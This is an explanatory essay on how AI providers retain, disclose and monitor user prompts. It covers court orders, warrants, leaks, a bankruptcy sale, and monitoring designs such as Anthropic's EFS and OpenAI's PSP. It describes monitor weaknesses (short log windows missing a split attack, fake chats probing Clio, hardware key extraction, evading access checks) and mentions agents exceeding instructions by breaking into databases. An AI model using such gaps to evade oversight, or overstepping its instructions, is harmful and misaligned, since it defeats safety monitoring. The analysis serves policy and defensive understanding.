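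The publishers also asked OpenAI to hand over chats, first requesting 120 million of the tens of billions it had kept and later accepting 20 million, according to Mondaq (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes business and API customers. All of these chats were older than the preservation order, and OpenAI had them because it keeps consumers' chats until users delete them.

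In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang refused, saying a complete analysis needed the seemingly irrelevant chats too. She relied on three protections listed by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026): the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it had a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

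The protections are worth having because a lawyer who leaked the chats would be defying a court. Removing names and addresses protects people less reliably, because what they write about their lives often identifies them.

OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). On that count, nearly everyone whose privacy was intruded on when the publishers received the chats had nothing to do with the copying. But the unrelated chats are needed to judge how rare copying was, and the publishers could hardly check OpenAI's figure without them. The publishers are also concerned with whether ChatGPT competes with them as a source of information, which it can do without copying a sentence.

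In a motion for sanctions in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI already had other searchable logs without identifying details, and that its misdescription of them forced the court to settle for the 20 million. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, reported that a lawyer for the New York Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". If the allegation about the logs is right, a better search of data that OpenAI had already anonymised might have spared some users. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

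### Police and prosecutors

Police usually want the records of a particular person. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and handed over information from 132 accounts, according to company figures that Forbes reported. That was very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the figures are two years old and people now use chatbots for much more.

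In October 2025, Forbes described what it believed was the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data. US agents were looking for the administrator of websites carrying child sexual abuse material. The suspect had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared a couple of harmless prompts, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. The agents used the warrant to ask OpenAI who had entered the prompts, and for that person's other conversations and payment details. They identified the suspect mainly from other things he had said. A provider can trace a prompt to a user in the way the agents requested only if it has kept the text.

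Users in legal trouble may also not realize that asking a chatbot for advice can be less private than asking a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that the defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. The government had found them on devices it seized, so Anthropic did not have to hand over anything. But one of Rakoff's reasons was that the defendant had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to the authorities. A provider's terms can therefore weaken a user's position in court even if nobody reads the provider's logs.

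### Leaks

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories in plain text and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. It is much harder to establish whether somebody else had copied the logs first.

Deleting the chats sooner would have helped at DeepSeek, but strict rules about which employees may read prompts would not have, since nobody there had to break a rule for the chats to be exposed. If a company sends a provider 10,000 prompts a day and the provider deletes each one after 30 days, the log never holds more than 300,000. If the provider deletes nothing, the log holds 3.65 million after a year. An intruder who copies the 30-day log still gets the most recent month of prompts, which is probably the most valuable part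 for a business.

### When the provider goes bankrupt

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, some of which posed as therapists or doctors. After it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its users' chats were among the assets for sale. They came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The records also included profiles, internet addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI's own safety monitoring had given to users it flagged, which were some of the most sensitive data in the sale.

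Users had reason to expect more privacy. Character.AI's privacy policy had told them, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that one of its "therapist" characters told testers from two consumer groups that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me".

The opening bid of $10 million in Character.AI's sale came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company registered in Delaware one day before Character.AI selected it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that under the sale contract, the chats would move without further consent and the privacy promises would end when the deal closed. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the buyer would not have to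 follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

The judge approved the opening bid on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, which turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the court also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

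Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the service and receive users' information so that users can keep their characters and chat histories. Character.AI will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. This is a real concession, because two days earlier Hong (2026) had reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the auction included them. But it can protect only the minors Character.AI knows about, and some children presumably gave a false age.

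The company also says the buyer is committed to its privacy standards. Users would be better protected if the judge wrote that commitment into the sale order. The hearing is due on December 7 and 8. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it is clear whether Character.AI had the right to collect the data. Deleting all the data would protect privacy best, but some users would lose conversations they care about, so the fairest solution may be to ask each user whether to delete theirs.

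### Reporting threats

A provider that reads prompts will sometimes find one that suggests somebody is about to be hurt. American law has long required online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, the law permits services to tell the authorities but has mostly not required it.

OpenAI drew criticism in August 2025 when it said that human reviewers looked at chats in which users planned to harm others, and might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Some users were alarmed that the police might hear about their chats at all.

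In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and OpenAI was criticized for not having warned the police about the attacker. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content, and that some employees had wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company had decided that the chats did not show a credible and imminent risk, and it contacted the police only after the killings. It then changed its rules and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new ones.

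OpenAI's first decision may still have been reasonable given what it knew. Suppose reviewers see 2,000 accounts a year with disturbing violent content, and two of these users will later attack someone. Reporting all 2,000 might prevent both attacks, but it would also send the police to 1,998 people who would have hurt nobody, including novelists and people in a mental health crisis, for whom a visit from armed officers can be dangerous. If reviewers could narrow the 2,000 to 50 that included both attackers, most people would probably want those 50 reported. No published figures show which case is closer to reality.

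Fear of being reported may also stop people from confiding in a chatbot that might have talked them down. A provider can reduce that fear a little by publishing its threshold for reporting users and how many it reports.

### Whether a promise not to look is enough

A provider's promise that its staff will not read prompts helps protect users from curious employees, especially if an outsider can check the access log. It is weak protection against the other dangers because it binds only the provider, and only while the company exists and keeps its terms the same. Wang's order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete, and a privacy policy does not prevent a thief from reading stolen prompts.

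The New York Times case is good evidence that not storing prompts works better. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were the only ones whose prompts OpenAI did not have to keep, because it had none. However, a court that can order a company to stop deleting its logs might also order it to start keeping some. The provider also still knows who its customers are and what they paid, and a ZDR agreement with the model developer does not stop an app's maker from keeping its own copy of the prompts. Willing advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers metadata and safety signals, who holds the encryption keys, and which countries' authorities can reach the servers.

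ZDR also leaves the customer to rely on its own records after a key theft or a mistaken ban, because the provider has no prompts to review.

Ordinary users mostly don't face this choice, because providers offer zero data retention (ZDR) to businesses. They can delete their chats, which normally removes them within 30 days. But people who deleted chats in the summer of 2025 could not have known which ones OpenAI would still have a year later.

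## Monitoring without the provider keeping the prompts

A provider that stores no prompts has few to hand over to a court or lose in a theft, but it can't compare this week's requests with last week's. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began offering some business customers a way around this trade-off. The customer stores the prompts, and the provider's software reads them without showing them to the provider's staff. Other designs show reviewers summaries of many conversations, or use hardware that keeps the operator from reading prompts while the model processes them.

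### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, 2026, for customers that could not accept its 30-day storage rule. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the start of a public beta in late November.

Under EFS, classifiers still screen each request. The prompts and answers then go to storage in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. Anthropic's automated system analyses a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen passwords or keys. It can also detect AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

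When the system finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor answers. The customer's security team collects the case and looks up the conversations in its own logs. No Anthropic employee has to see anything. On Amazon Bedrock and the version that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment.

Customer review has an advantage over provider review. A bank's security team knows whether the bank hired penetration testers this month, while Anthropic would have to guess from the text. The team can therefore dismiss many false positives in minutes.

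But the arrangement loses some benefits of central logs. Several investigations described earlier depended on linking accounts that had seemed unrelated. With EFS, each customer's prompts are stored separately, and it is unclear whether the automated system can compare traffic between customers. Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic will not train classifiers on the stored data, so an attack on one customer does less to improve protection for others.

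How long the logs are kept also limits what monitoring can find. According to The Stack, customers store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer may delete its logs after a week, the system can only find patterns that show up within a week.

Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes a separate option for data that stays in Anthropic's storage, where the customer controls the encryption key. If the customer disables the key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data after about an hour. If the customer deletes the key, nobody can recover the data. The customer's cloud provider also logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, so a customer could spot unexpected use. The key protects the stored copy but not the prompt in use, because the model has to read the prompt to answer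 it.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store, read and move the data. This should cost little. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day, each with 500 kilobytes of files and text, would accumulate 150 gigabytes of logs in 30 days. At typical cloud prices of about 2 cents per gigabyte for a month's storage and 9 cents per gigabyte moved out of the cloud, it would pay about $17 a month. It would probably spend far more on people to review the alerts.

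### When the customer is the misuser

If a customer is itself misusing the model, EFS sends the alert to that customer. In its announcement, Anthropic did not say whether it would also receive a copy, or what it would do if a customer ignored an alert.

Anthropic may still have safety classifier results to act on. In May 2026, before EFS, it kept these results even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), to enforce its rules. If it does the same under EFS, it can see, for example, that a company has triggered the hacking classifier 400 times, but it can't read the requests to find out why.

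The other safeguard is limiting which customers are eligible. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for a ransomware gang, though one of its employees might misuse the model, and that employee might work on the team that receives the alerts. Eligibility rules therefore partly replace review by Anthropic's own staff, which is an argument against opening EFS in its present form to everyone.

An outsider who takes over the customer's cloud account could cause similar trouble. Attackers with full control, as in the ShinyHunters case, could probably also delete logs and alerts. A careful customer would keep the logs in a separate account, where its ordinary administrators cannot erase them.

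### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing (PSP) two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. Like EFS, PSP automatically looks for patterns across stored prompts and answers. It differs mainly in who receives the alerts. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees its category and severity and uses these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who is misusing the model therefore cannot hide the alert from OpenAI.

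The drawback is that OpenAI has to decide with very little information. An alert marked "hacking, severe" could concern a criminal or a security firm doing its job. A customer that appeals can choose to share the relevant conversations, but an innocent customer may have to give up some privacy to get its account back.

PSP was only a preview in August. By late November, OpenAI had three arrangements that it offered to, or reserved the right to impose on, business customers who qualify for stricter data controls.

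| Arrangement | Where the prompts are | Who at OpenAI may read them |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | Storage that the customer controls | Nobody |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's storage, in encrypted logs | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI's storage, for flagged content | Human reviewers |

All three have an exception for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

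The second arrangement gives weaker protection than the first. In August, OpenAI said that when it stored the prompts, the customer would control the keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. The later exception for legally required review suggests that OpenAI can obtain readable text in at least some cases. A court might then be able to get the prompts from OpenAI, as the publishers did in the New York Times case. Under the first arrangement, the court would have to get them from the customer.

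Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer on particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". This lets OpenAI examine a customer it distrusts, and Anthropic described no equivalent for EFS. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a guilty customer can stop before the recording starts, and OpenAI will not have the earlier prompts.

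Neither company's announcement included a test of how many attacks its system detects, or how many false alerts it sends, compared with ordinary storage and human review. The companies should be able to test this by running staged attacks through both kinds of monitoring and counting the alerts.

### Summaries in place of conversations

Most people's chats stay on the provider's computers, so limiting what employees read matters more to them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic uses to study large numbers of conversations without having people read them.

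Clio first uses Claude to note the topic and other features of each conversation. It then groups conversations with similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and short description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups that contain too few users or conversations. Finally, Claude checks the descriptions for private details and arranges the groups under broader headings. An analyst sees a description such as "writing marketing emails for small shops" and a count. In a test with about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the pattern of topics with 94% accuracy.

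Anthropic has also used Clio to find misuse, including a network of accounts that produced spam to manipulate search rankings. No single conversation broke the rules, but the similar prompts stood out once Clio had grouped them. For enforcement, authorised staff can trace a suspicious group of conversations back to the accounts behind it, so the summaries do not make users anonymous to everyone at the company.

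With Clio, the provider holds both the conversations and the keys. Summaries protect users from routine reading by staff, but not from court orders, theft or the sale of the company in bankruptcy. The privacy checks also rely on a model's judgement. Someone who knows a few facts about a user could submit many fake chats similar to that user's real one, hoping that Clio would group them together and reveal something from the real chat in its description of the group.

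*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system publishes. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections of data that differ only in one person's data. For any set of possible outputs *S*, the system *M* must satisfy

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *S*) + δ.

Here ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. The system adds random noise to its calculations to stay within the limit.

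Differential privacy works well for learning what millions of people do with a model but badly for catching one criminal, because it limits how much any one person's data can affect the results. Suppose ε is 1, δ is close enough to zero to ignore, and the guarantee covers everything a user sends. If a warning would appear 0.1% of the time without the criminal's data, it can appear at most about 0.27% of the time with it.

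Anthropic's *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) describes a system in which Claude summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can start from an overview and go down to the cases that look worst. This can reveal harm that nobody thought to train a classifier for, and harm that adds up over many small tasks, such as running a click farm. It can also point a reviewer to a single user, which makes it more useful for enforcement but less private than Clio, which reports on large groups.

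### Hardware that the operator cannot read

All these designs require users to trust the provider's computers with readable text at some point. Confidential computing is meant to remove that need by protecting the prompt while the model processes it.

The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it, so that neither the machine's administrators nor its ordinary operating system can read it. Before sending a prompt, the user's device checks which software is running in the protected area, a step called remote attestation. The processor sends the device a digital fingerprint of the software, signed with a secret key built into the chip. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches a version the device trusts, the device and the processor set up a temporary key to encrypt both the prompt and the answer.

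WhatsApp, which Meta owns, has used such a system since 2025, for example to summarise unread messages. According to *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025), the model runs on AMD processors and Nvidia AI chips with their confidential modes switched on, and the user's phone checks the software against a public record. The system is also meant to prevent Meta from singling out one person's requests, which protects users from dishonest employees but would also stop an investigator from examining a suspect's requests.

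A provider using confidential computing could still monitor use by putting a classifier inside the protected area and letting out only a category and a severity, as in PSP. Users could check the software's fingerprint to confirm which software is running, but somebody would still have to inspect the code to establish that it doesn't leak prompts.

Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can improve both privacy and safety, but counts appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because every new classifier changes the fingerprint. When a dangerous jailbreak appears, the provider will want to install a new classifier within hours, but outside inspectors may need days to check it.

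The hardware also has weaknesses. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) built a device for less than $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret signing keys from up-to-date Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one. The attack requires physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against. Remote hackers therefore can't carry it out, but the operator's staff could. Confidential computing makes it harder and riskier, but not impossible, for a provider to read prompts secretly.

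### Computing on encrypted prompts

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the user's key can decrypt. The provider would run the model without being able to read the prompt.

Computing on encrypted data is still far too slow for large models. Each encrypted number takes up much more space than the original, and each multiplication adds noise that the computer must regularly clear away in a slow extra step. Encrypted arithmetic handles additions and multiplications best, so it has to approximate a language model's other operations with long chains of them. *Cachemir* (2026), one of the faster systems, needs just under 100 seconds on graphics chips to produce one token, or word fragment, with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. At that speed, a 400-token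 answer (about 300 words) would take roughly eleven hours.

Faster computation alone would not solve the monitoring problem. A provider could run a classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the user could read it.

### A stolen account and a ten-day attack

Suppose a thief steals an API key from an engineering firm and uses it for ten days to break into other companies. The thief splits the work into tasks that look harmless, and the classifier flags only one request on each of days 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The provider's software raises an alert when an account reaches five flags.

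If the software counts flags over the past 30 days, the fifth flag triggers an alert on day 9. If the log covers only seven days, there is no alert, because no seven-day period contains more than four flags. A good system would respond before the fifth flag, perhaps on the first or second day, when an account that normally checks bridge designs begins scanning strangers' networks at three in the morning.

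| Arrangement | What could reveal the attack | Who learns of it first |
|---|---|---|
| Provider stores prompts for 30 days | Flags, unusual activity and the text itself | The provider's investigators |
| ZDR alone | The number of flags, and changes in traffic | The provider, without the text |
| EFS | Patterns across requests, and signs of a stolen key | The firm's security team |
| ZDR with PSP | Patterns across requests | The firm in full, and OpenAI by category and severity |
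| Clio's large groups | Probably nothing, since only one account is involved | Probably nobody |
| Summaries of each account's activity | A description of repeated break-ins | The provider's reviewers |
| Confidential computing without monitoring | An unexpected bill | The firm, perhaps weeks later |
| Fully encrypted computation | An unexpected bill | The firm, perhaps weeks later |

EFS works well for the firm, because its security team can tell at once that nobody there was supposed to be scanning other companies' networks, and can cancel the key without waiting for Anthropic to investigate. If the alert comes on the second day and somebody reads it, the attack ends eight days early.

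The companies under attack may be worse off when the provider doesn't keep the prompts. When Anthropic's staff investigated the espionage campaign of 2025, they could identify the targets and notify them. Under EFS, the evidence is in the engineering firm's cloud, and the firm may not have the skill to work out who the victims are. Its lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. With PSP, OpenAI would know that something serious had happened but not to whom. Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce this problem by requiring customers, as a condition of access, to warn identifiable victims or share the relevant records with someone who will.

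### Large customers first

These protections mostly go to large organisations. Anthropic is admitting eligible customers to EFS in phases, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying does not guarantee access. OpenAI's customers need its approval for ZDR, and to use PSP with ZDR they must also set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its Mythos-class models, and that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses.

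The reasons for this are practical as well as commercial. An EFS alert is useful only if someone competent reads it, and a dentist's office with six employees has no security team. Small firms may get some of the benefit indirectly, since Anthropic says it is working to support EFS in other companies' products that serve eligible customers. But a small firm that buys an AI tool from such a company might have to trust the seller, instead of Anthropic, with its logs.

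Individuals can already use confidential computing for free in WhatsApp, but only for the features Meta has built, not for a frontier model. EFS would suit individuals badly because an anonymous criminal could ignore the alerts. PSP is a more promising basis for a consumer version because OpenAI learns the category and severity whether or not the customer cooperates. A chat app could keep the key on the user's phone and give the provider only those two facts. The hardest problem might be that someone who forgot to back up the key and then lost the phone would lose every saved conversation. Many people would rather let the provider keep a copy.

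## Who is refused access

Large organisations also find it easier to get access to the strongest models. A would-be user may face up to seven checks, depending on the model, and each excludes some people who would have done no harm.

| Check | What the provider looks at | How a misuser can pass | Who may fail without being a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Internet address, phone number or billing address | Hide the location, or use a reseller | A student in Tehran |
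| Age | A stated birth date or an identity document | Lie, if no document is needed | A 17-year-old who reports software flaws |
| Payment | A bank card or billing account | Use somebody else's card | Someone whose card the provider rejects |
| Identity | A passport or driving licence, and a selfie | Recruit a person with a clean record | Someone without a valid document |
| Ownership | Who controls the company | Conceal the real owner | Staff of a Chinese-owned dental software firm |
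| Profession | The employer and the intended work | Pose as a security firm | A self-taught researcher with no employer |
| Programme membership | The importance of the applicant's systems, and how secure they are | Get a job at a member organisation | A small firm whose software few people use |

A criminal who steals a member's account may get past all seven at once, because its owner has already passed them.

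### Country and company ownership

Anthropic refuses access to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, among other countries, and ChatGPT is also unavailable in China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI offers Daybreak, its access programme for security work, in only some of the regions where people can use ChatGPT.

Country checks work better against casual users than determined ones. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a connection appear to come from another country and costs a few dollars a month. Anthropic does not serve China, yet it has accused Chinese companies and their affiliates of collecting more than 44 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. The checks still exclude people who obey the rules, such as a student in Tehran.

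Until September 2025, companies from restricted countries could also use Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended this by barring organisations whose owners control them from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes the rule as the first of its kind announced by a major American AI company, with a possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

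Anthropic's main reason is that the law in countries such as China can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also fears that subsidiaries could build military applications, distil its models, or use them to compete with American and allied technology companies, though this last concern is partly commercial. The fear of legal compulsion is a serious reason to keep sensitive abilities from a company that has done nothing wrong, but a weaker reason to deny the dental software firm help with its invoices.

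The rule is also harder to apply than it looks from the 50% figure. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Spain. The Chinese company's share of the Spanish firm is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but the rule's wording about control would presumably still exclude the firm, because the Chinese company controls it through the holding company. If a French investor then bought the holding company, the Spanish firm would become an acceptable customer, even with the same staff doing the same work.

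The Decoder named Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. Nine months later, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of its largest reported distillation campaign. This suggests the rule mainly stops companies that are open about who they are.

### Age, payment and proof of identity

Anthropic asks for a passport or other government document and a live selfie before it unlocks certain features, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. An outside company, Persona, checks them. Anthropic can ban an account that fails the check, so an honest user with a damaged passport may risk losing the account as well as the feature.

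OpenAI asks more of individuals who apply to Daybreak. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key. The key is a small device containing a secret that nobody can copy, so a thief who has only the password cannot sign in. An identity check establishes who opened an account, but not who is using it now. Because criminals often use stolen accounts, the key may well prevent more misuse than the identity check does.

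These rules shut some people out by accident. A user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account. An employee whose company manages the account cannot turn on the required security settings, so depends on the employer to apply. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the people affected. It apologised, but they had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of regaining access.

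A refusal is hard to contest. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, although the applicant may get another attempt. Anthropic has an appeal form for approved teams that think it has wrongly blocked their work. American lenders must tell rejected borrowers the main reasons, and a similar rule for AI providers would let honest applicants correct mistakes. But dishonest applicants would also learn what to fake, so a provider might reasonably give its reasons to a second reviewer outside the company instead.

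### Professional vetting

Anthropic has separate programmes for security work and for biology. The security programme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), gives approved security professionals models with fewer blocks. It is open to customers who are on paid plans or reach Claude through a linked cloud account, but not to free-plan users.

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and the company approved the same afternoon. This serves people with recognisable security jobs well, but the person who defends a small school's network may be a teacher who also has administrative duties.

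The strongest version of Anthropic's current model, Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an organisation doing general software or office work cannot get it. Such an organisation loses little, because the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. An unapproved penetration tester loses far more, because Fable's classifiers block much of that job.

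### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected defenders its Mythos Preview model before anyone else had a comparable one. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it.

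Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Members used it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

In June, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joined them, many in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any new member's software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

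Choosing members this way makes sense when places are scarce, because repairing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But a water company with 30,000 customers would be unlikely to qualify, even if its defences were very weak. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. If that means 200,000, the roughly 200 members were about one in a thousand of those expected to need them.

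All the launch partners Anthropic named were American. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Financial Times reported that NATO, Samsung and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those that joined in the June expansion, though Anthropic had not confirmed this. If the report is right, ENISA got access to the model about eight weeks after JPMorganChase.

Smaller security firms had a commercial reason to object to being excluded. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that success in their industry used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products and could use Mythos Preview for months while smaller competitors could not.

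Anthropic has since widened access. From August 2026, customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but could not talk to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because the user receives a patch or an alert and cannot ask for an exploit. Some risk remains, because an attacker could copy open-source code, present it as their own project and learn its flaws from the scan.

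In October, Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one called Specialized Access. Qualifying security teams can now apply for the tier that suits their work, and every tier includes a Mythos model. This addresses much of the complaint that access went to a hand-picked group, although it came six months after the launch.

### Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber

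OpenAI let people apply for access from early on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In June the programme became part of Daybreak, a wider set of security tools and partnerships, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak now has two access tiers.

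| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Intended work | Analysing malware, checking reported flaws, testing repairs | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Fewer refusals on | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | These, plus Astra and the GPT-6.2 models |
| Specialised hacking models | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

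An independent researcher who passes every check therefore still gets the standard blocks on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI says it is working to extend the reduced blocks on Astra to Blue members. A contract or purchase does not guarantee admission to either tier, even for a large customer.

Members may test a system they do not own if the owner has authorised it. They may not share or resell their access, or build it into a product for customers. A small company that hires a member benefits from the model without qualifying itself. OpenAI also invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access, but again does not guarantee that they will get it.

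### What the head start achieved

Defenders justify selective access by arguing that somebody will eventually have these abilities without restrictions, so the people who maintain important systems should get them first and repair what they can. Glasswing's first members had about five months before the open-weight GLM-5.3 became available.

By May 22, most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. These repairs protect anyone who installs the update, including people without access to the model.

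Progress was much slower in open-source software, where the people who find a flaw often can't fix it themselves. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 projects. The figures below come from its progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and cover flaws of high or critical severity.

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had assessed | 1,752 |
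| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive without prior assessment. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a known patch. By early June, 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported across all severities had been fixed, or about 6%, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

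These figures are early. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic had probably missed some repairs. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If a lone volunteer receives 20 of them and fixes one at a time, the last repair comes after 40 weeks, long after the five-month head start ends. For that volunteer, having to fix the flaws Glasswing found without help is a bigger problem than being excluded from it.

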